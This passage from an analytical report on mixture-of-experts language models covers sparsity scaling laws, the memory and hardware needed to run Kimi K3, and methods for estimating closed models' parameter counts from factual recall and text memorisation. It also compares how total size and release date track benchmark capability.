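The broadest of these studies, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), comes from Amazon. The team trained about 150 MoE models from scratch, with 0.22 to 79 billion total parameters, 0.1 to 2.7 billion active parameters and 50 to 98 percent sparsity. In the law they fitted, loss at any fixed compute budget falls steadily as sparsity rises across the tested range, so the sparsest model in that range always has the lowest predicted loss. Near 100 percent sparsity, the formula predicts that loss rises again.

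These laws give a rough idea of what K2's extra experts were worth. Liew and colleagues found the following relation at a fixed number of tokens:

```
loss ∝ total^(−0.052) × experts^(0.023) × experts used^(−0.018)
```

One study's formula predicts that going from 519 to 688 billion total parameters and from 192 to 256 experts lowers loss by about 0.8 percent. The Amazon law predicts about 0.4 percent, or 0.005 nats. It also predicts that cutting the training data from 10 to 8.5 trillion tokens would raise loss by 0.006 nats, which cancels the gain. Both estimates extrapolate far, since K2 has nearly nine times as many parameters as the largest model behind the Amazon law and more than 200 times as many as the largest in the other study. Still, both suggest that raising the total by a third, with the same active count, lowers loss very little. This fits SK Telecom's view that K2 improved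 because of its data.

### When more experts stop paying

The studies so far treat every FLOP as equally expensive, but developers pay for chips over a period of time, and no training run uses all the operations the chips could perform. The share that goes into the model's own arithmetic is called utilisation. Sarkar and colleagues built a tool, MOSAIC, that predicts each design's utilisation on a given cluster and then looks for the lowest loss the cluster can reach in the time available.

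Their simplest example trains a model on 32 NVIDIA B200 GPUs for five days. Under the scaling law alone, the best sparsity is 98.5 percent, the highest allowed, with a budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The cluster can't deliver that many operations in five days for any model sparser than 96 percent. When each design is limited to the tokens it could process in that time, the best sparsity falls below the maximum, and the predicted loss is 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest model's. On 512 GPUs, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the densest.

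Repeating the search for clusters of 128 to 1,024 GPUs and periods of 10 to 40 days gave a best sparsity between about 91.5 and 96.3 percent, with no trend. The best active count rose from about 15 billion to 58 billion on the largest cluster. These results imply that a developer with more hardware should build a model with a larger total, but mostly because it can train more active parameters. Commercial models are close to this sparsity range, with A.X K2 at 95.2 percent, Kimi K3 at 96.3 and Kimi K2 at 96.8.

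These optima are predictions, and one comparison in the study suggests that they may be too low. To check MOSAIC, Sarkar and colleagues trained four of its designs. Two had the same 8.5 billion active parameters, but one had 128 experts per layer and 250 billion total parameters, while the other had 32 experts and 66 billion. MOSAIC predicted that the larger model's utilisation would be 36 percent lower, but the measured gap was about 8 percent. If the tool generally overstates how much extra experts lower utilisation, the true optimum is sparser than it predicts. They also warn that the exact designs depend on their hardware and on fairly basic training software. The existence of a limit is more certain than its location, because the overheads that cause it are easy to identify.

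Training has to keep several numbers in memory for each parameter, even an idle one. For K2, SK Telecom kept a four-byte main copy, a four-byte gradient (the correction to apply) and two running averages of two bytes each, or 12 bytes per parameter. The 169 billion added parameters therefore needed about two terabytes for a single copy of the model, roughly the usable memory of eleven B200 GPUs. Li and colleagues so advise developers to choose the expert size first, then add as many experts as memory allows.

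No single chip can hold a model like K2. SK Telecom divided each layer's 256 experts among eight GPUs. In every layer, each token's data must travel to the GPUs that hold its eight experts, and the results must travel back. The company kept this traffic inside one server, where the links between chips are fastest. Sarkar and colleagues found that spreading experts over more GPUs helped within a single server but hurt beyond it.

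A developer can also make room for more parameters by putting different groups of layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. But the later stations are idle while the line fills, and the earlier ones are idle while it empties. K1 needed 16 stations, while K2 needed only eight despite having more parameters, because the newer B200 chips have more memory.

GPUs come closest to their top speed on large matrix multiplications, and extra experts break the work into smaller ones. K2 mostly trained on four passages of 4,096 tokens at a time. With eight of 256 experts running per token, each expert got 512 tokens on average; with a pool of 192, each would have got 683. Some lost speed can be worth accepting. In the Amazon study's main example, with 256 GPUs and 20 days, the best design had a predicted utilisation, or share of top speed, of 12.4 percent. A denser design would have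 completed over 50 percent more useful operations on the same cluster but ended with a higher loss.

A larger pool also leaves each expert with less to learn from. The average expert processed one token in 24 in K1, or about 420 billion tokens over pre-training, and one in 32 in K2, or about 260 billion. Without correction, a router also tends to overuse a few experts and underuse the rest, but an underused expert still counts towards the parameter total. Sarkar and colleagues call an expert "starved" when it receives less than 5 percent of an equal share of the tokens. They had to modify the usual routing method in several ways to keep the number of starved experts close to zero.

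## What does the total reliably measure, and can it reveal hidden model sizes?

An expert that the router rarely picks takes up as much memory as a busy one. The total parameter count is therefore a good measure of the space a model needs:

```
memory for weights = total parameters × bytes per parameter
```

Developers choose how many bytes to use for each parameter. Training usually needs two or four, but many developers release their models in a rounded ("quantized") form that needs one byte or less. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, but only about 1.4 terabytes in Moonshot AI's four-bit (half-byte) format. A model with 2 trillion parameters at one byte each would need more memory than K3 in that format, so the parameter total is useful for comparing memory needs only if the number of bytes per parameter is also known.

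### Storing and running Kimi K3

The files are somewhat larger than 1.4 terabytes. When the cloud company Hyperstack (2026) downloaded them, they measured 1,560.94 gigabytes. Two details explain nearly all of the difference. The four-bit format adds an eight-bit scale factor to every group of 32 parameters, so each one really costs 4.25 bits. And Moonshot AI's configuration file exempts attention, the shared experts and a few smaller parts from the four-bit format. If those parts, about 55 billion parameters, take two bytes each, the sum is:

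```
experts          = 2.72 trillion × 4.25 bits   ≈ 1,445 GB
everything else  = 55 billion × 2 bytes        ≈   110 GB
download         ≈ 1,555 GB
```

The exempt parts are 2 percent of the parameters and 7 percent of the download.

The whole model has to fit into the fast memory of the chips that run it. Featherless' *how to run kimi k3 locally hardware requirements*, a guide from a company that sells access to K3, explains why the small active count doesn't reduce the memory needed. The router can pick any 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, and nobody can predict which ones the next token will need. If one of them is on a disk or in slower memory, generation stalls until it loads.

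According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), written by the team behind a popular program for running language models, K3 can "barely fit" in a single NVIDIA DGX B300. That server has eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes each, or 2.3 terabytes in total. The weights take up two thirds of this, and the rest has to hold the running record the model keeps of every conversation. With the previous generation of chips, the minimum is 16 GPUs, because eight B200s hold at most 1.54 terabytes, slightly less than the size of the download.

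Moonshot AI recommends a much higher number, 64 or more accelerators. Fewer can run K3, but less economically. Moonshot AI's announcement explained that inference becomes more efficient when more chips share very fast connections. A small installation can still be quick for one person. The vLLM project measured 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 GPUs, and 370 when a small helper model drafted tokens for K3 to check.

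K3 can run on hardware below the official minimum. Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s, older GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which vLLM's instructions don't list. The rented machines cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, and K3 was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. A medium-sized company or university department with some technical skill could therefore run a private copy.

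Running K3 is harder for individuals. Enthusiasts have made copies with much stronger rounding, and *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a guide to them, lists one of 594 gigabytes, or about 1.7 bits per parameter. Rounding this severe generally makes a model worse. According to the guide, this copy needs 610 gigabytes of memory, which an expensive workstation can provide but an ordinary computer can't. The guide also mentions someone who ran K3 on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory by reading the weights from its solid-state drive as needed. This is slow because the experts for a single token contain 49 billion parameters, or about 26 gigabytes at K3's normal precision, and a drive that reads 7 gigabytes per second would need nearly four seconds to load them.

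Copying the model is much easier than running it. Its files fit on a two-terabyte consumer drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second transfers them in about three and a half hours. The same calculation gives the time a thief would need to copy a closed model's weights. A dense model with K3's 104 billion active parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take 28 minutes. A large total therefore hinders theft only slightly, but it makes the stolen model harder to use because the thief also needs the GPUs to run it.

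### Facts need parameters

Total parameters also limit how much a model can remember. A model can work out 17 × 24 without having seen the answer, but it can't work out the year a particular bridge opened, so it has to have stored it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) uses this limit to build a test that tracks a model's size.

The reasoning starts from earlier estimates that language models store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If all we know about an institution is that it was founded between 1500 and 2025, its founding year carries about nine bits, since 2^9 is 512. Better training can't reduce that amount, so a model that knows a given number of such facts needs a minimum number of parameters. Skills differ from facts in that a method for solving equations covers endless cases, and a better-trained model may fit it into fewer parameters.

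Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Most of the harder ones ask for facts from Wikidata, such as the founding year of a museum, or for a computer scientist's field together with a paper, system or colleague. Li defined the tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing size. Tier 3, for example, contains questions that a model with 32 billion parameters answered and one with 7.6 billion did not. The tier 5 landmark was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, and the tier 6 landmark was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. None of the six could answer the questions in tier 7.

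In the first version, from April 2026, a correct answer earned one point and a refusal earned nothing, while a wrong answer lost a point. A model's score was the average over the seven tiers. Li then fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

```
score = 0.147 × log10(total parameters) + constant
```

Each tenfold increase in size added about 14.7 percentage points to a model's score, and the fitted line accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.917). As a check, Li left each model out in turn and predicted its size from a line fitted to the others. About 69 percent of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size, and 88 percent were within a factor of three.

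For the 37 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters, with an R² of 0.79 against 0.51. In a revised version of the paper, which no longer penalises wrong answers, the figures are 0.67 and 0.41. Both results fit Liew and colleagues' finding that total parameters explain more of the variation in small models' loss than active parameters do. They also make sense if facts are spread over all the experts, since an expert that is idle for one question may store the fact needed for another.

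The total's advantage over the active count is probably smaller than these R² values suggest. Two outside researchers who reran Li's analysis pointed out that the active counts of the 37 models mostly lie between 10 and 40 billion. A range that narrow limits how much the active count can explain, however good a measure it is. Size estimates based on the total were typically off by a factor of 1.49, compared with 1.69 for the active count, so the total is still better, but not by a wide margin.

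Li's finding about change over time is firmer. On many reasoning tests, newer models do as well as older ones several times their size. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, scores at a fixed model size rose by about two points a month. If factual recall had followed one well-known estimate of this trend, scores on Li's questions would have risen by 1.17 points a month at a fixed size. Across 96 open-weight models released between September 2023 and April 2026, Li found a change of −0.10 points a month, with a 95 percent interval from −0.31 to +0.08. The two outside researchers controlled for the developer and the model family and changed the scoring, and the result held each time.

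So a model released in 2026 seems to know about as many obscure facts as a model of the same size from 2023, despite improvements in training methods. This makes recall an attractive measure of size. Estimates based on recall also depend less on an operator's hardware and profit margin than estimates based on price and speed do.

### From recall back to size

Anyone who can question a closed model can measure its score and estimate its size from Li's line. The first version did this for dozens of closed models. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, and the 9.7 trillion figure spread quickly on social media. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-largest estimate, at 5.3 trillion.

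Small differences in score imply large differences in estimated size because the scale is logarithmic. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 percent. That 3.9-point lead implies that GPT-5.5 has 10^(0.039 / 0.147), or about 1.8, times as many parameters.

Li's estimates can be roughly checked against the totals developers have stated for a few closed models. Musk gave 3 trillion for both Grok 3 and Grok 4, and Li's first estimates were 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 3.2 trillion for Grok 4. Alibaba announced the preview of Qwen3-Max at more than a trillion, and the estimate was 685 billion. All three stated figures lie within the 90 percent intervals, but each interval runs from a third of the estimate to three times it, so the test is easy to pass. The match also doesn't confirm Musk's figures, since a stated total of one trillion would also have fallen within the Grok 3 interval.

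The two outside researchers found two serious problems. The first concerned how wrong answers were scored. In the first version, Li wrote that tier scores were not floored at zero, so a model that bluffed through a hard tier could score below zero there. The published numbers, however, did have a floor. This mattered a great deal because small models bluff much more than large ones. A small model that guesses wrongly on nearly every question in tier 6 scores close to −100 percent without a floor. With a floor, it scores zero, the same as a model that refused every question.

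The floor therefore raised the scores of small models and made the line too flat. On a flatter line, a large model's lead in score corresponds to a much larger lead in size.

The second problem was faulty questions. The researchers flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong. These included 86 of the 345 questions about computer scientists, in which the name belonged to at least two well-cited researchers. Other flagged questions asked about places or institutions that share a name with several others.

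When the researchers removed both the floor and the flawed questions, a ten-point lead corresponded to 2.3 times as many parameters, down from 4.8 times on the original line. The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The fit to the open models also got worse, with R² falling to about 0.82. The researchers took the size of the change in the estimate as a sign that the method is unreliable, and did not offer 1.5 trillion as the true size.

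Li replied publicly with a table of alternative estimates. The table below gives those for GPT-5.5, in trillions of parameters, with the reasoning mode off and all the original questions included.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Line fitted to all 89 open models | Line fitted to the 37 MoE models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Makes no difference | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Half a point | Yes | 8.3 | 8.4 |
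| Half a point | No | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| One point | Yes (as first published) | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| One point | No | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Li chose the settings that best fitted the open models, which is reasonable but doesn't settle which estimate is right. The best fit to all 89 models in the table has an R² of 0.920 and gives 8.3 trillion parameters, while the best fit to the MoE models alone has an R² of 0.826 and gives 4.2 trillion. The outside researchers tried a penalty of a quarter of a point, which fitted the open models better still, with an R² of 0.925, but gave closed models sizes that they thought were implausibly low. Several lines can fit the open models about equally well and then diverge beyond the largest of them, where GPT-5.5 would be if it has several trillion parameters.

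Li conceded that no single figure was honest given this spread, and that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li added that an AI agent had produced the paper and code in about four days, and that nobody else had reviewed them before they went online. The revised version drops the penalty, which makes the floor irrelevant, and reports an R² of 0.910 over 93 open models. It still has only two reference points of a trillion parameters or more, so most estimates for the largest closed models remain extrapolations.

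Many models also refuse to answer when they are unsure, and dropping the penalty doesn't solve this problem. In the revised version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6 percent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scores 51.1 percent. The older model refuses 15 percent of the tier 5 questions and the newer one 85 percent. At the revised slope of 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, the difference in scores would make the older model about 22 times as large as the newer one. It seems much more likely that Anthropic trained the newer model to be cautious. For models like these, Li treats the estimates as lower bounds.

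Some of the evidence does suggest that GPT-5.5 has more than 1.5 trillion parameters. In the first version it scored 38.5 percent on tier 6, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 1.0 percent. It would be odd for GPT-5.5 to remember so much more if it were the smaller model. But tier 6 consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered and Kimi K2.5 did not, so it may favour models that learned from the same kinds of text as Google's. The scores also include a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that guesses a lot can know a fair number of the answers and still score near zero. On tier 7, only two of 188 models scored above 1 percent with the penalty, but the best models get 22 to 28 percent without it.

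### Lower bounds from famous texts

A more cautious approach estimates only a minimum size. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Ivica Nikolić (2026) tested how well models had memorized texts that nearly every developer will have included in training, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. If models trained on the same texts, differences in how much they memorized should come mainly from differences in size.

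The test uses short passages from 37 texts, with 100 passages from each text at each of six lengths between 4 and 24 tokens. The model has to give the next word after each passage. It gets each question in five wordings and is marked correct if any of its five answers is right. This produces 222 accuracy figures per model, plus a second set with the model's accuracy on four obscure texts subtracted. Nikolić then used these figures to estimate a minimum model size in two ways.

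The first way reduces the whole profile to one number and fits a curve relating that number to size, using 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters (R² = 0.95). When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size, so half the predicted size serves as the lower bound.

The second method compares the model with each of the 19 dense models. If it has memorized the texts significantly better than a dense model with 124 billion parameters, it counts as having at least 124 billion. This test can never give more than 405 billion, the size of the largest dense model in the set. It was wrong about one time in ten when Nikolić tried it on pairs of dense models. The final bound is the higher of the two methods' results.

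For a mixture-of-experts model, the method assumes that recall can't exceed that of a dense model with the same total, since only some of the experts take part in each prediction. The size of a dense model with equal recall is therefore a lower bound on the total. Nikolić checked this on 16 open-weight MoE models and reported that every bound was below the true size, but one of the listed sizes looks wrong. WizardLM-2 8x22B is listed at 176 billion parameters, which is eight times 22 billion, and its bound is 151 billion. But it is a retrained version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has only about 140 billion. If so, the bound is too high, and the method worked on 15 of the 16 models.

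On those 15 models, the bound was between 11 and 60 percent of the true size. Size alone doesn't explain that range, because recall of famous texts can differ greatly between models with about the same total. Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro both have about a trillion total parameters, but before any halving, the curve put Kimi K2.5 at 667 billion and MiMo-V2-Pro at 198 billion. The total limits how much a model can store, and how close the model gets to that limit depends on its training data, design and training time.

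Nikolić's bounds for 21 closed models include 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6, 217 billion for GPT-5.3 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. The bounds usually put each company's products in the expected order of size. They are much less useful for comparing companies, because models of very different sizes can have the same bound. MiMo-V2-Pro, with a trillion parameters, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion, both have a bound of 111 billion. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 also have this bound. Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger, but the sizes of these three could still differ widely.

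If a developer trained its model not to recite books, perhaps for copyright reasons, the method would underestimate the model's size. It also requires the model's reasoning mode to be switched off, so it can't be used on some of the best-known closed models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The table compares the estimates, in trillions of parameters, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. It includes Kimi K2.5 as a check because that model's size is public.

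| Model | Li, first version | Recalculated without floor and flawed questions | Nikolić, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–28.7) | 1.5 (0.3–8.3) | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 (1.8–15.6) | 1.4 (0.2–8.0) | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 (0.6–5.1) | 0.66 (0.1–3.8) | 0.41 |
| Kimi K2.5 (true size 1.0) | 3.1 (1.0–9.4) | 0.68 (0.1–3.9) | 0.41 |

The first version overestimated the size of Kimi K2.5 by a factor of three, partly because the model was used to help define the tiers, which ensured that it did well on tier 5. The recalculation underestimated its size by about a third. For Opus 4.6, the figures support a total of at least several hundred billion parameters, and probably more, since the lower bounds for open models of known size were mostly far too low. These tests can't determine whether it has one trillion parameters or five.

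Another group of researchers reported in July 2026 that the restricted interfaces through which companies sell access to their models still leak information about the models' size. In tests on 32 open models, whose sizes are public, the group estimated parameter counts to within 53 percent for models with more than three billion parameters. An error of that size would be small enough to distinguish a GPT-5.5 of 1.5 trillion parameters from one of 9.7 trillion, but a closed model might behave differently from the open ones tested.

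## How well does the total track general capability?

If OpenAI published the exact parameter count of GPT-5.5, outsiders would know how much memory the model needs and roughly how many facts it could hold. They would learn less about how well it can reason, write software or finish a long task, because size and general capability have been only loosely connected since 2023.

### Early doubts about counting parameters

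Before anyone had built a large language model, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018) argued in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* that parameter count is a poor proxy for a model's complexity and for the hardware it needs. In their experiments at Salesforce, an LSTM, which reads text one step at a time, took 726 milliseconds to process a batch of text. A QRNN with the same settings, which does much of the reading in parallel, took 233. Parameter count was also an unreliable guide to quality. On a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, one earlier network with 21 million parameters did slightly better than another with 64 million.

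*The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021), by Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues at Google, made a more general case by comparing three types of transformer, each at several sizes. A standard transformer has separate parameters in every layer. A Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters in every layer, so it stores few of them but does a lot of arithmetic with each one. A Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, which stores many parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token.

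The models ranked differently depending on whether the team compared quality at a given number of parameters or a given number of FLOPs. The Universal Transformer was among the best for its parameter count but looked inefficient for its FLOPs. The Switch Transformer fell short for its parameter count but looked excellent for its FLOPs, and it also did well on speed. A team that used only parameter counts to choose a design to scale up would have picked the wrong one for its computing budget.

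Dehghani and colleagues treated parameters as a resource that models use, so a model did better on their charts if it reached a given quality with fewer of them. Companies that advertise a record total instead present using more parameters as an achievement.

### The best models shrank after GPT-4

Between 2023 and 2024, the leading models appear to have become much smaller while getting better. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), an essay for Epoch AI, traces the growth of OpenAI's models from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 within two years, and to an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4 less than three years after that. If the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had continued, the leading models of December 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. Erdil instead estimated around 200 billion for GPT-4o and around 400 billion for Claude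 3.5 Sonnet.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both score higher than the first version of GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI gives that first version a score of 126, GPT-4o 129 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130. Anthropic's October 2024 update of Sonnet scores 134.

OpenAI and Anthropic had not published these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from what customers could see.

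| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for one user | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | not stated | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most about 55 | none offered |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100 to 150 | about 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | about 400 billion |

Erdil used Epoch AI's model of the cost of running language models to calculate how fast, and at what price, a company could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on NVIDIA H200 chips, assuming $3 per chip-hour. A model has to be much smaller than GPT-4 to comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second. Allowing for a profit margin, a version about one eighth the size of GPT-4 fitted GPT-4o's price and speed, which suggests that GPT-4o has roughly 200 billion parameters.

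The estimate for Sonnet is less certain. A very well-tuned system might just be able to serve the full GPT-4 at Sonnet's price and speed without losing money. Erdil assumed that Anthropic makes a profit, so Sonnet had to be much smaller than GPT-4. Sonnet also stayed fast with prompts of 100,000 tokens, so 400 billion parameters seemed a reasonable guess.

Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The error could be larger because nobody outside the companies knows their margins, and a thinner margin than assumed would mean a larger model. The calculation also treats GPT-4o as a smaller GPT-4 with the same design. If GPT-4o is sparser than GPT-4, it could have more total parameters at the same price and speed.

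Even if these estimates are two or three times too low, both models would have far fewer than 1.8 trillion parameters. Open-weight models, whose sizes are known, show the same pattern. By late 2024, Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, had both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a broad index of benchmarks.

### Why smaller models could be better

One of Erdil's explanations is a correction to the theory of how to spend a training budget. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues had favoured large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022 the Chinchilla study, from DeepMind, found that a developer gets the most from a given amount of compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two. For a dense model, the standard compute formula gives:

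```
GPT-3:             6 × 175 billion × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP
Chinchilla rule:   tokens = 20 × parameters
                   compute = 6 × parameters × 20 × parameters = 120 × parameters²
same compute:      parameters = √(3.1 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 51 billion
                   tokens ≈ 1 trillion
```

By this rule, OpenAI should have made GPT-3 less than a third of its actual size and trained it on over three times as much text. DeepMind tested the idea on its own models. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, was better than its predecessor Gopher, which had 280 billion. Epoch AI estimates that they took almost the same compute to train, 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 6.3 × 10^23 for Gopher.

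The new law doesn't explain the whole reduction. The same calculation for GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP gives about 420 billion parameters, twice Erdil's figure for GPT-4o. Another reason is the cost of serving customers, which the Chinchilla rule ignores. After ChatGPT, demand grew faster than companies had expected, and every extra active parameter adds to the cost of each use. Companies can save money by "overtraining", or training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends. Meta did this with Llama. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both have versions with 70 billion parameters, but training compute rose about tenfold, from 8.1 × 10^23 to 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the score on Epoch AI's index rose from 113 to 123.

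Companies can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. Erdil thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. If so, the capability of these models came partly from larger models that customers never used.

The remaining two reasons concern reasoning and synthetic data. A reasoning model may write ten tokens of working for every token the user sees, so a developer has more to gain from a small model that generates tokens quickly and with little compute. Developers also use compute to generate better training text with AI models, so training compute can rise while the model stays the same size.

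These are an outsider's explanations, and Erdil did not estimate how much each contributed. But they all involve trade-offs that developers face, in which they improve the model by putting resources into something other than parameters.

### What happened to forecasts of size

Forecasters who extended the trend in model size were badly wrong. In 2022, Epoch AI found that language models had grown by five orders of magnitude in four years. At that pace, they would have grown more than a thousandfold again by the end of 2024.

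Epoch AI has since shifted its focus to training compute, and the data behind its capability index includes compute but not parameter counts. Training compute kept growing through the years when models shrank. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, GPT-4.5 used 3.8 × 10^26 in February 2025, and Grok 4 used 5.0 × 10^26 that July, although it labels the Grok figure speculative.

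Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, because developers could switch to the Chinchilla rule only once and better chips make larger models affordable. Erdil put the probability at about 80 percent that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and at about 60 percent that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

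Published sizes can't settle the first forecast, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not published totals for Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. Two models from February 2025 fit the forecast. Epoch AI describes GPT-4.5 as the largest model in OpenAI's GPT series, and Musk later said Grok 3 had 3 trillion parameters. But DeepSeek-R1 had 671 billion, Llama 4 Maverick 400 billion and Alibaba's Qwen3 235 billion. The first open-weight model to pass 1.8 trillion seems to have been Kimi K3, in July 2026.

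GPT-4.5 also performed worse than its size would suggest. It scores 137.7 on Epoch AI's index, below OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier (142.8), and even o3-mini, a small reasoning model (141.6).

The second forecast runs until 2028 and so far looks likely to hold. Tenfold growth from Grok 3's 3 trillion parameters would mean a model of 30 trillion. The largest total Musk has mentioned is 10 trillion, for a model in training in April 2026.

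Erdil also calculated that existing chips could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters for about $3,000 per million output tokens, but guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer. Kimi K3 is such a model, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a price of $15 per million output tokens.

### Sizes and scores side by side

The sizes of open-weight models are known, so their size, release date and capability can be compared directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index suits this comparison because it covers several years. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes its statistical approach, which comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who sat different exams. The approach jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model, so a model can be scored without being run on every benchmark.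 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about eight points.

The scores below all come from the version of the index that Epoch AI used for an analysis ending in May 2026.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 113.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 115.5 |
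| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 125.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 129.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 133.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 131.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 133.1 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 140.6 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | July 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 145.8 |
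| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5 billion | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 148.2 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 146.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 146.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | February 2026 | 35 billion | 3 billion | 144.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 151.6 |

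In a straight-line fit to these sixteen models, release date alone accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores. The total, on a logarithmic scale, accounts for 41 percent by itself, but much of that is the effect of date, because the newer models in the table also tend to be larger. Date and total together account for 95 percent, about four points more than date alone. Using the active count instead of the total gives almost the same result, 94 percent.

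In the combined fit, a month of progress adds about one point and a tenfold increase in total parameters adds about 4.4, so ten times as many parameters matched about four months of progress. This ratio is rough, because most scores have a margin of several points either way and a different selection of sixteen models would change the numbers. It would be surprising if another selection showed parameter count mattering more than release date, since newer small models in the table often beat older large ones. Qwen3.5 35B, for example, has about a twelfth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B and scores nearly 16 points higher.

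The date reflects everything that developers learned or bought over the period, including better data, more compute and training for reasoning. Moonshot AI's models improved without growing. K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 all have 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters (Artificial Analysis, 2026), as does Kimi K2. On Epoch AI's index, K2 scores 140.6, K2 Thinking 145.6, K2.5 148.2 and K2.6 151.6, a gain of 11 points in nine months. Meta's 70-billion-parameter models gained 14 points between Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.3 in December 2024, slightly more than the gap between the 8-billion and 405-billion versions of Llama 3.1.

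A later version of the index also covers two of the large Chinese models of spring 2026. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, a score of 149.7, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion, a score of 152.7. The margins of error overlap, so the smaller model may not be better, but the larger one has no visible advantage.

Comparing recent models with each other largely removes the effect of date. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, a German-language comparison of open-weight models from late 2026, lists the following scores on version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index. The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

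| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 billion | 25 billion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
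| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
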